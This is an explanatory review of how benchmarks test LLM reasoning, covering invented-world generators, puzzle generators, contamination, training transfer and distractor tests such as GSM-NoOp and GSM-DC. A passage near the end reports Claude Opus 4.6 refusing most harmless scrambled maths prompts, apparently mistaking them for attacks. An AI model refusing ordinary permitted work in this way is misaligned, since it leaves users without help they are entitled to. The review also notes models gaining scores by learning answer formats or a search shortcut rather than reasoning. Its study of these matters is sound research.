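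4. **Compute the answer.** The program looks for every X and Y that satisfy sister(Ivo, X) and son(X, Y). It finds X = Lena and Y = Piers.
5. **Write the text.** Ivo's article includes "The sister of Ivo Tarn is Lena Tarn." Lena's includes "The son of Lena Tarn is Piers Tarn." A model needs both sentences.
6. **Check the question.** The program confirms that it found exactly one answer and that the articles contain every fact the solution uses.

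If Lena had a second son, Hugo, the program would find two answers. The author could then discard the question or ask for both names. The check would miss another fault in this tree, which is that Piers is the only male apart from Ivo, so a model could answer by elimination without working out who Ivo's sister is. A larger family with more males would fix this.

### PhantomWiki

*PhantomWiki*, by Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), generates whole populations of invented people. Its program grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child, until it reaches the number of people the user wants. It makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. Everyone gets a name, a date of birth that fits the tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies. Templates turn these facts into a short encyclopedia-style article about each person.

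A program written in Prolog, a language for logical rules, uses the same facts to find every correct answer to a question. Many questions have several answers, so models reply with a list. The score, F1, combines the share of listed names that are correct with the share of correct names that the model listed. If the answers are Piers and Hugo and the model lists only Piers, those shares are 1 and ½, so F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½), or about 0.67.

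Users can make questions harder by chaining more relations. "Who is the friend of David?" can become "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" Some relations also make questions harder than others, because the articles mention only close relatives and friends. Finding a nephew takes two steps (a sibling, then the sibling's son), and finding a second cousin takes five.

Users can also make searching harder by adding people. At about 1,000 people, the articles no longer fit in a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Generating a universe of a million people took just under four hours on ordinary processors.

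The team tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 score, in percent, for three ways of supplying the articles.

| How GPT-4o received the articles | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the prompt, with examples of step-by-step reasoning | 50.7 | 41.0 | Too long |
| The top four results of one search | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Repeated searches while reasoning | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |

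A single search did badly because the question doesn't name the people in the middle of the chain. To find the nephew of David's friend, a model has to get the friend's name from David's article and then look for the friend's article. When GPT-4o could search repeatedly, the size of the universe hardly affected its score.

Longer chains lowered the scores of every model with every method. Scores were close to zero on questions of five or more steps with a single search, but stayed above that level until about 15 steps when all the articles were in the prompt. Varying the two settings separately therefore helps show whether a model is failing to find the articles or failing to connect them.

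### Invented documents by people and by models

PhantomWiki's articles list facts in sentences built from fixed templates. Other benchmarks use invented documents that read more like ordinary writing, which people or a language model must write.

For *RepLiQA* (2024), researchers hired a data-annotation company to produce documents of about 1,000 words, each with five questions and answers. Some questions have no answer in the document, and the model should recognise this. The work took about three months, and the researchers reviewed small samples twice in the first month. Their description of the process comes partly from the company. They could not rule out that a writer had borrowed from a real event.

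*NeoQA* (2025) uses a language model to invent news. The model creates timelines of ten events, one event at a time, taking account of the earlier events and the people and organisations in them. It then writes news articles about the events and, separately, questions. Each article and question is linked to particular facts in the timeline, so a program can choose a set of articles that includes the evidence needed to answer a question or omits some of it.

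NeoQA also includes questions with faulty assumptions. Suppose the articles report that a bridge closed on Monday because of cracks. One type of question contradicts the articles, as in "Why did the bridge close on Friday?" Another adds a detail that the articles don't confirm, as in "Who found the cracks in the north tower?" A model that answers either question has not checked it against the text.

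The NeoQA paper warns that a model asked for fictional news may retell real events with only the names changed, so the story would still be recognisable.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, tried to prevent such borrowing by varying the premises. They gave GPT-4o some unusual words and a year to include in each short premise. GPT-4o expanded the premise into an outline of people, places and details, then used the outline to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about each document. The team avoided science fiction and fantasy because it wanted the documents to resemble ordinary web text.

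### What a closed-book test shows

Kirchenbauer and colleagues filtered their questions with a closed-book test, in which a model answers without seeing the documents. GPT-4o tried each question once without the document and once with it, and the team kept a question for its multiple-choice tests only if GPT-4o could not answer it without the document.

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly by guessing, by using knowledge of something real that resembles the invented story, or through contamination. If its training ended before anyone wrote the documents, contamination is impossible, so its score measures how often guessing and real knowledge succeed. A later model that scores much higher may have seen the documents, but it may also just be better at guessing.

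Question format affects how often guessing works. According to *Citation Failure* (2025), NeoQA's questions have six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. A score of 30% without the articles would suggest that some options are implausible or that the model knows something relevant.

Models can also use common sense to guess the answers to open questions. If an invented town floods, a model asked why the school closed can easily guess that the flood was the cause. Filtering with GPT-4o catches many such questions, but a stronger model may guess some that GPT-4o could not.

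### What happens after publication

Invented facts are new only until a model trains on them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this by training Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. With repeated training on the invented documents, the models began to reproduce their endings word for word. They almost never did this for invented documents left out of training.

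The models also got better at multiple-choice questions about the documents, even though they had not trained on the questions, so keeping the questions secret is not enough if the documents are public. Accuracy improved least when the models trained on the structured outlines and more when they trained on the varied documents. This suggests that summaries and discussions of a published story could help a model learn its facts. The team cautions that some of the improvement may have come from learning what the invented stories are generally like rather than particular facts.

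RepLiQA delayed contamination by releasing its documents in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025. Each part stayed out of public training data until its release, which allowed controlled tests of contamination using the unreleased parts. All five are now public, so a model trained on recent web text may have seen any of them. Extending the set would mean paying people to write more documents, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues can generate new ones by running their program again.

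### Faults in generated text

Text from a language model can contradict the facts it is supposed to describe. Gong and colleagues tried using Llama 3.3 70B to write PhantomWiki's articles, but found factual errors and went back to templates. Such an error can make the answer key wrong even though the program computed the answer correctly from its database.

Templates have the opposite weakness, producing text that is consistent but repetitive. If every article gives a person's job in the same wording, a model needs to learn that wording only once. A search for the question's words may also find the right article more easily than it would if the articles phrased the fact in different ways. A good score on such articles doesn't show that a model can cope with ordinary prose.

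Generated names can match those of real people. PhantomWiki has about 15 million combinations of first name and surname, and some probably do. This is usually harmless, because knowing about a real person doesn't reveal the hobby of an invented one. A famous name is riskier, since it could prompt a model to recall facts that conflict with the article. Searching for existing uses of each name, as MemoReason did, would find these matches.

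### BeyondBench

Puzzles don't need invented people or documents. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, generates 44 kinds of computational task. The 29 easy tasks include arithmetic, sorting and counting. The five medium tasks, with 49 variations, ask for the next term in a number sequence. The ten hard tasks, with 68 variations, include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The paper's total of 117 variations covers only the medium and hard tasks.

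A program calculates the answers to easy tasks directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku, a solver finds every valid solution, and any of them counts as correct. In N-Queens, the player places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. A four-by-four board has two solutions, so an answer key with only one would sometimes mark a correct answer wrong.

The program also avoids problems whose solutions would not fit in the model's output. Solving the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. At 12 tokens a move, a full answer needs about 3,060 tokens, not counting reasoning.

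Srivastava and colleagues tested models both without tools and with a calculator, web search and Python. The table shows accuracy in percent. The models are from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

| Model | Easy: no tools | Easy: all tools | Medium: no tools | Medium: all tools | Hard: no tools | Hard: all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4 | 97.3 | 61.6 | 81.7 | 50.3 | 71.7 |
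| GPT-5-mini | 91.7 | 96.1 | 64.4 | 79.7 | 41.4 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3 | 96.1 | 33.6 | 80.1 | 22.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 89.4 | 58.7 | 72.3 | 42.1 | 61.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 96.4 | 75.1 | 81.8 | 59.6 | 71.4 |

Letting models run programs helped most, raising GPT-5's accuracy on nine-by-nine Sudoku from 12.3% to 67.2%. With tools, the score measures whether a model can write and use a suitable program. Without them, it also measures whether the model can keep track of a long calculation in text.

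Some of the apparent benefit of tools may come from more reasoning. GPT-5-nano's scores with all tools match those on the main leaderboard, where it ran at maximum reasoning effort. In a separate experiment, more reasoning effort alone raised its accuracy on easy tasks from 52% to 96%. The paper does not make clear how much reasoning effort the model used in the runs without tools.

The leaderboard also lists GPT-5's scores with tools but gpt-oss-120b's without them, and the paper concludes that GPT-5 is 12.27 points better on hard tasks. When neither model had tools, gpt-oss-120b was about nine points better, and when both had them, the two were almost level.

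### Whether a public generator contaminates its own test

A good generator makes it very unlikely that an exact test question is in the training data. A PhantomWiki universe of 50 people has 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 possible friendships. Each may or may not exist, which gives more than 10³⁶⁸ possible friendship networks, even before counting differences in families, jobs or hobbies. Gong and colleagues expect this variety to make the benchmark resistant to contamination, but they left testing that to others.

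Srivastava and colleagues make a similar argument for BeyondBench. They estimate a less than one in a thousand chance that a generated problem is already in a training set of a trillion items, because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. But 10¹⁵ is a count of combinations of settings and random seeds (the numbers that start a random generator), and different combinations can produce the same problem. N-Queens with an empty board has only nine versions, for boards from 4 to 12 squares wide, and a memorised solution would pass. Most of the other tasks vary far more.

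Web search raised GPT-5's score on BeyondBench's hard tasks by only 0.5 points in one of the paper's tables and 1.5 in another, compared with 16 to 17 points on three published maths tests. This difference is good evidence that the answers to BeyondBench's hard tasks are not available online, but it doesn't show whether a model could be prepared for them by training on tasks from the same generator.

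To test this directly, the researchers generated 66,000 problems from one random seed, trained five models on them, and tested the models on problems from another seed. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on worked answers.

| Model | Easy: before | Easy: after | Medium: before | Medium: after | Hard: before | Hard: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.5 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 51.4 | 8.1 | 18.8 |
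| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 | 89.2 | 30.3 | 68.4 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5 | 88.4 | 37.9 | 72.1 | 22.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 76.8 | 15.5 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 19.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.5 | 94.2 | 63.4 | 81.4 | 52.1 | 66.8 |

Srivastava and colleagues cite the smaller gains on hard tasks as evidence that the benchmark resists this kind of training. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K test questions, which raised its score there from 83.2% to 99.1%. New random seeds prevent near-perfect scores from memorised answers. But practice still produced large gains, and two of the five models more than doubled their scores on hard tasks.

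The paper attributes the remaining difficulty to the hard tasks being NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method for solving them stays fast as the problems grow. This explanation is weak because the generated problems are small. A logic problem with eight true-or-false variables has only 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments. The Tower of Hanoi is not NP-complete and has a simple, well-known solution. Better training could therefore raise these scores further.

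Training a model on problems from the program that generates a benchmark counts as contamination only when some of those problems closely match the test questions. Otherwise the model has practised the question type, and testing it on new questions from the same program will not detect that practice.

### Whether practice on puzzles transfers

Generators are useful to developers for training because they supply unlimited questions with answers that a program can check. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem several times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *TRON* (2026), which generates visual puzzles for this purpose, names four similar systems for text: Reasoning Gym, SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE.

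*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice on one kind of puzzle helps with other tasks, which it should not do if it teaches only the puzzle's format. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on some categories from their library of more than 100 puzzle generators and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Other effects were small or negative. Training on algebra lowered its score on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

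The team also trained two models on generated maths problems and tested them on established benchmarks. On GSM8K, both gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

A model may score higher only because it has learned to put its answer where the grading program reads it. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for using the right answer format, whether or not the answer was correct. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 score on HotpotQA, the set of questions that combine Wikipedia articles, from 2% to 43%. The large gains in Reasoning Gym came from a bigger model in the same family, so some of them could also come from learning the answer format.

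Kabra and colleagues' main experiment used PhantomWiki universes, generated arithmetic problems and two kinds of Reasoning Gym puzzle. Each set had 10,000 training questions and no real facts. Reinforcement learning on any of them improved small models' answers to questions about real Wikipedia articles. It also helped with PhantomWiki questions that had more steps than any in training. Training on real questions worked better still, but those questions cost more to produce.

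The training method affected the results. The table compares reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions, both using arithmetic problems generated by GSM-Infinite. Transfer was tested on HotpotQA.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B: GSM-Infinite (%) | Qwen3-0.6B: HotpotQA (F1, %) | Qwen3-1.7B: GSM-Infinite (%) | Qwen3-1.7B: HotpotQA (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 35.7 | 13.5 | 59.4 |
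| Worked solutions | 77.4 | 40.0 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 47.9 | 85.3 | 66.6 |

After training on worked solutions, both models solved about 77% of the generated problems, but the larger one, Qwen3-1.7B, got slightly worse on HotpotQA, so its score on the generated problems alone would have been a very misleading measure of its progress. Reinforcement learning improved both scores. However, rewarding only the answer format raised Qwen3-1.7B's HotpotQA score to 64%, so better reasoning may account for little of its gain. The same format reward raised Qwen3-0.6B's score only to 38%, so format can't explain most of that model's improvement.

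### Learning to search in invented worlds

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *PhantomEnvironments*, by Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026). They trained four small models to search PhantomWiki articles for answers, using about 55,000 questions. The models then searched collections of real documents. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score rose from 44.2% to 64.1% on HotpotQA and from 16.2% to 35.4% on FRAMES, a harder benchmark whose questions can require up to 15 articles.

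Some of these gains could again come from learning the required format. To control for this, the team trained the same models in the same way on real Wikipedia questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on real questions gave better results on three older benchmarks, averaging 56.7% against 52.2%. Training on invented questions gave better results on SynthWorlds and FRAMES, which use newer Wikipedia material. Since both groups had learned the format, this second result suggests that the invented worlds taught the models something useful about searching.

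Training on invented worlds also made some models rely less on familiar names. On SynthWorlds, Qwen2.5-3B's familiarity gap fell from about 8 points to almost zero, whereas training on real questions widened it to 11. But Phi-4-mini's gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points after training on invented worlds, because its score with real names rose slightly more than its score with invented ones.

Models can also learn a shortcut in training that works only in the generated world. In one version of the training, the team added conditions to the questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The models learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby or job was often enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and did worse on real questions than models trained on simpler questions.

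### Learning or test preparation

These gains can reasonably be called learning. Srivastava and colleagues argue that picking up a general method from similar problems is exactly what BeyondBench should measure. A model that can solve any new Sudoku has learned to solve Sudoku, even if it practised on thousands of them. The PhantomWiki results are stronger evidence, because the models also improved on real documents that shared no facts or sentence patterns with their training data.

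The gains from training on a benchmark's generator can be seen as test preparation because people take the score as evidence of more than skill at the benchmark's tasks. BeyondBench presents its results as evidence about reasoning in general, not about 44 particular tasks. After training on the generator, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.4% overall. (Its three published category scores average 62.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Even the lower figure is above the 53.4% scored by Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times larger and had no such training. A leaderboard would rank the smaller model higher, although the experiment gives no evidence that it is better at anything except BeyondBench's tasks.

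Both descriptions can be right, depending on the claim. As with GSM8K, practice doesn't undermine a claim about performance on similar problems, but a claim about reasoning more broadly needs evidence from tasks the model hasn't practised. With GSM-Infinite, for example, scores on generated arithmetic rose by more than 60 points, but scores on HotpotQA did not improve.

Keeping a generator private would make it harder for models to practise on its puzzles but, as with secret questions, would prevent outside checks. A benchmark author could instead publish most of the generators and keep private a few that need similar skills but have different rules and wording. Practice would be a likely explanation if a model did much better on the public puzzles than another model that had not trained on them but had similar scores on the private ones.

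## Adding distracting text

Puzzle generators and school textbooks usually give only the facts needed for the answer. A model trained on such problems can do well by using every number in the question, even if it can't identify what each one is for. Distracting text can expose this weakness, and authors can add it to an existing benchmark without changing the answers.

The additions fall into four broad groups. The examples in the table use a problem about a boy called Oliver who picks kiwis.

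| Addition | Example | What it tests | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings and typing errors | "Oliver pikcs 44 kiwis xq7" | Reading damaged text | Confirm that the numbers and names the solver needs are still readable |
| Unrelated passages | An article about railways before the problem | Keeping to the question | Search the passage for the question's names and facts |
| Related but irrelevant facts | "Five of the kiwis were small" | Choosing which facts to use | Recompute the answer, and have people solve both versions |
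| Long background text | A novel with the kiwi facts scattered through it | Finding the facts | Ask the question with the background alone, which should make it unanswerable |

Typing errors are only loosely distractors, because they damage words instead of adding them. Their effect depends on which words they damage. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) swapped letters in maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Errors in the text needed for the solution lowered accuracy by about 21 points, while errors in an equally long irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. A test with typing errors therefore mostly measures whether a model can recover the damaged words.

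### Keeping the answer the same

A program that generates a problem can also guarantee that an added fact doesn't change the problem's answer. *DERELAB* (2026), a generated test of everyday logical reasoning, does this with facts about blocks. If the premises lead to the conclusion that block A is on the table, adding the fact that block A is red should make no difference. The program also generates "trap" facts, which look relevant because they share words or negative prefixes with facts in the real chain of reasoning.

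*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) creates irrelevant text by copying the real chain of reasoning and changing the people in it. If a series of rules shows that Veda is generous, the added text contains the same rules about other people. The program then shuffles everything together. Because the irrelevant rules have the same form as the real ones, a model has to keep track of whom each rule is about.

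Adding isolated facts, such as a block's colour, is a weak test for strong models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most newer and larger models ignored these facts, although several did worse when the prompt included worked examples.

Adding text also makes a question longer, and length alone might lower a score. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this with a second set of additions that have the same length and numbers but are less tempting to use. For the kiwi problem, one version might mention five small kiwis, and the other might mention five trees that Oliver walked past. If only the version with small kiwis leads to mistakes, neither the length nor the extra number caused them.

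### GSM-IC and the small kiwis

Freda Shi and colleagues published GSM-IC, the forerunner of these maths tests, in 2023. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes it as 100 GSM8K problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added before the final question. Adding "Max has 1000 more books than Mary" to one problem led the chat version of Llama 2 70B to a wrong answer. Sentences on the same topic as the problem reduced accuracy the most.

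In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to their GSM-Symbolic templates and called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In its best-known problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

Sunday's number is 2 × 44 = 88, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

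The table compares accuracy on GSM-NoOp with accuracy on the standard GSM-Symbolic variants and on P2, the version with two extra clauses that do affect the answer.

| Model | Standard variants (%) | Two relevant clauses added (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, chat version | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
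| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These results are historical, as every model in the table dates from 2024. Extra length or difficulty can't easily explain them, because adding irrelevant information hurt all five models' performance more than adding two clauses that required extra calculation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the errors as a sign that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. For example, models often treated any mention of a discount as a cue to multiply. This interpretation fits the kiwi answers, but the errors don't show that the models could not reason at all, because o1-preview still solved more than three quarters of the problems.

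### Whether the added clause is really irrelevant

People usually mention details because they are relevant. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post named after the philosopher of language Paul Grice, applies this to the kiwi question. If a well-meaning friend asked it, the writer would assume that the small size of the five kiwis was relevant, perhaps because a kiwi has to reach a certain size to count. On this view, a model that answers 185 has followed a normal rule of conversation.

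The objection is stronger for some problems than for others. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a $19 ream of paper. The question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, and the answer is $291. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's bill and is wrong on any reading of "now".

Another problem is much less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and got $63 − $24 = $39. The word "if" suggests subtracting them, and a person might well do the same.

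An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues partly answers the objection. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its own irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. This should have shown the models that such clauses didn't matter, but Llama-3-8B did no better with the examples and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Both models are small, though, and may have missed the pattern.

The Apple researchers did not test their problems on people, including children. Their view that schoolchildren are much better than the models at recognising irrelevant details, reported in a Los Angeles Times column, *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024), is plausible, but their study did not test it.

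Apple also never released GSM-NoOp, so outsiders can't count its ambiguous clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a replacement made for testing models from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Claude and GPT-5.5 then labelled every clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and GPT-5.5's labels were used to choose which questions to keep. Using another company's model helps catch clauses whose ambiguity Claude missed. Human solvers would be a better check, because two models may both interpret a clause in a way that people don't.

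### GSM-DC: controlling the amount of distraction

GSM-IC adds a single sentence to each problem, so it can't show how accuracy changes as distractions accumulate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, introduced GSM-DC to measure this. Its program represents a problem as a graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. One of the paper's problems, about shops in different districts, works like this:

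1. **Build the solution.** The Arts Campus has 3 general supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets.
2. **Fix the question.** The solver has to find the number of meat markets, 4 × 4 = 16. The benchmark keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers, so the expected answer is 1.
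3. **Attach branches that lead nowhere.** The number of seafood shops equals the sum of the three quantities above. The Engineering Campus has 4 supermarkets. Neither number helps to find the meat markets.
4. **Write the problem.** The program turns each relation into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

The added quantities can't change the answer, because they may depend on the solution but the solution never depends on them. For instance, the seafood shops are an added quantity that depends on the meat markets, which are part of the solution.

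Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and solutions of two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, the accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy fell less on problems with fewer steps.

These percentages are for "step accuracy", a strict measure that requires every equation to be right and every step to stay on the solution path. A cautious solver who worked out the number of seafood shops before answering would fail. Final-answer accuracy held up much better, but it is a generous measure because there are only five possible remainders, and a model that guessed would be right about a fifth of the time.

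The paper also fits a formula to the results, in which the error rate E grows with the number of distractors m:

E ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, the paper reports that δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The 0.49 figure doesn't match the published accuracies. Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81% as m went from 1 to 15, which implies a δ of about 0.13. A δ of 0.49 would have pushed the error rate past 200%. The safe conclusion is that more distractors caused more errors, especially in longer problems.

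### Practising with distractors

Yang and colleagues next trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 problems with solutions of up to 15 steps. They repeated the training with different amounts of distracting text. The table shows step accuracy in percent.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps: clean | Up to 15 steps: distractors | 16 to 22 steps: clean | 16 to 22 steps: distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
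| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Moderate number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Distractors lowered the score of the model trained on clean problems by 46 points. After training with many distractors, the model's score dropped by only four points, and it did just as well on clean problems. Most of the original drop therefore came from a lack of practice with irrelevant text, and any developer can supply that practice.

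Training with distractors did little to improve accuracy on problems longer than any in the training set. Oddly, training with few distractors lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points, even though the training problems were nearly clean. The results also come from one small model, so they are weak evidence of how larger models would respond.

### "Lost in the Noise"

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with much longer distractors, most over 12,000 tokens. They made three noisy versions of each of 11 existing tests by adding an unrelated document, an old chat on another subject, or text that looked relevant to the question but did not help.

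Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the related distractors, then checked that each one left the correct answer unchanged and did not reveal it. These checks removed 2.7% of the questions and left 2,766. Using the same model for both steps is a weakness. The paper also describes the related texts for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as conflicting, which suggests that they contradict the solver's existing knowledge as well as distract.

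The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on five of the tests and its average over all 11. BBEH-Mini is a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and TauBench Retail tests whether a model can use tools to serve a shop's customers.

| Test | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Related distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
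| BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| MuSiQue | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| TauBench Retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The paper uses the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores pull down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 on TauBench Retail. With the arithmetic mean, its score would have fallen from about 48 to 27, a drop of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop would have been 29% instead of the published 38%.

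The paper also overstates the effect of random text. It attributes Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, to random content. In its own results, Gemini scored 60.5 with related distractors and 90.0 with random documents.

Models wrote longer answers and made more mistakes when the distracting text was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the extra writing probably came from models trying to use or rule out text that looked relevant. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because a confusing question could cause both.

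Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether more reasoning helps. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false but authoritative statements to medical questions. With more reasoning, the rate at which GPT-5.4 was misled fell from 39.6% to 36.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.7% to 65.0%. False statements are a harder test than irrelevant ones because a model has to reject them as well as ignore them.

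Training again helped when Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for picking out the useful information. With related distractors, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, so most of the gain did not depend on the extra reward.

### DAGGER: which facts distract and what they cost

In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) compared three kinds of related but irrelevant fact by adding them to Bangla versions of two sets of school maths problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. GPT-4.1 and then a native speaker with mathematical training checked that each answer stayed the same. This left 3,685 problems. The table illustrates each kind with Oliver's kiwis and gives the range of error rates across the models.

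| Kind of distractor | Possible addition | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same type of object, belonging to someone else | "Oliver's sister picks 30 kiwis." | 46–94 |
| A different property of the same objects | "Each kiwi weighs 80 grams." | 24–81 |
| An event with no effect in the end | "Oliver planned to give away 12 kiwis but kept them." | 27–86 |

Facts about other people's objects were the hardest to ignore, perhaps because they are in the same units as the answer. For example, the sister's 30 kiwis can be added to a count of kiwis, unlike a weight in grams.

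Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, was the most accurate overall, but distractors lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 70.5% on MGSM and from 81.1% to 66.9% on MSVAMP. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 to 3,700 tokens on MGSM and from 1,800 to 3,500 on MSVAMP, so the distractors nearly doubled the compute needed to run it. The researchers limited answers to 7,168 tokens, and some of the errors may come from answers that were cut off.

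DAGGER solves such problems by having the model write the calculation as a graph and mark each quantity as relevant or irrelevant. A program then does the arithmetic. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 trained to do this scored 64.0% and 66.8% on the two sets with distractors, using about 360 tokens per problem, compared with 3,100 for Qwen3-8B. Its training problems had no added distractors. Marking relevance seems to have helped, since removing the marks lowered accuracy on MSVAMP with distractors by five points.

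### Why the 2026 results differ

Frontier models look far more resilient in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which alters the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. Some changes reverse the letters or words, some write the problem in a zigzag across a grid, and one puts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Three interleave two problems by line, word or letter.

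On average, the changes lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The open models lost much more, with Nemotron-7B dropping 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most prompts with scrambled symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attacks. A benchmark that counts refusals as wrong answers should also report them separately, since a refusal doesn't measure mathematical ability.

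The disagreement arises mainly because most of these changes obscure the problem without adding irrelevant facts, and the prompt includes instructions for undoing nearly all of them. Even when two problems are mixed together, the instructions are to solve only problem A. The kiwi problem includes no such instructions, because its whole difficulty is deciding whether the small kiwis matter.

The effect of distractors also varies by subject. Lee and colleagues found that related distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on AIME 2025 by only 4.5 points, and Golikov and colleagues found similar resilience. The model's large losses in Lee and colleagues' test were on logic puzzles, document questions and customer service. However, the AIME distractors were much shorter than the others, so competition maths may not be unusually resistant.

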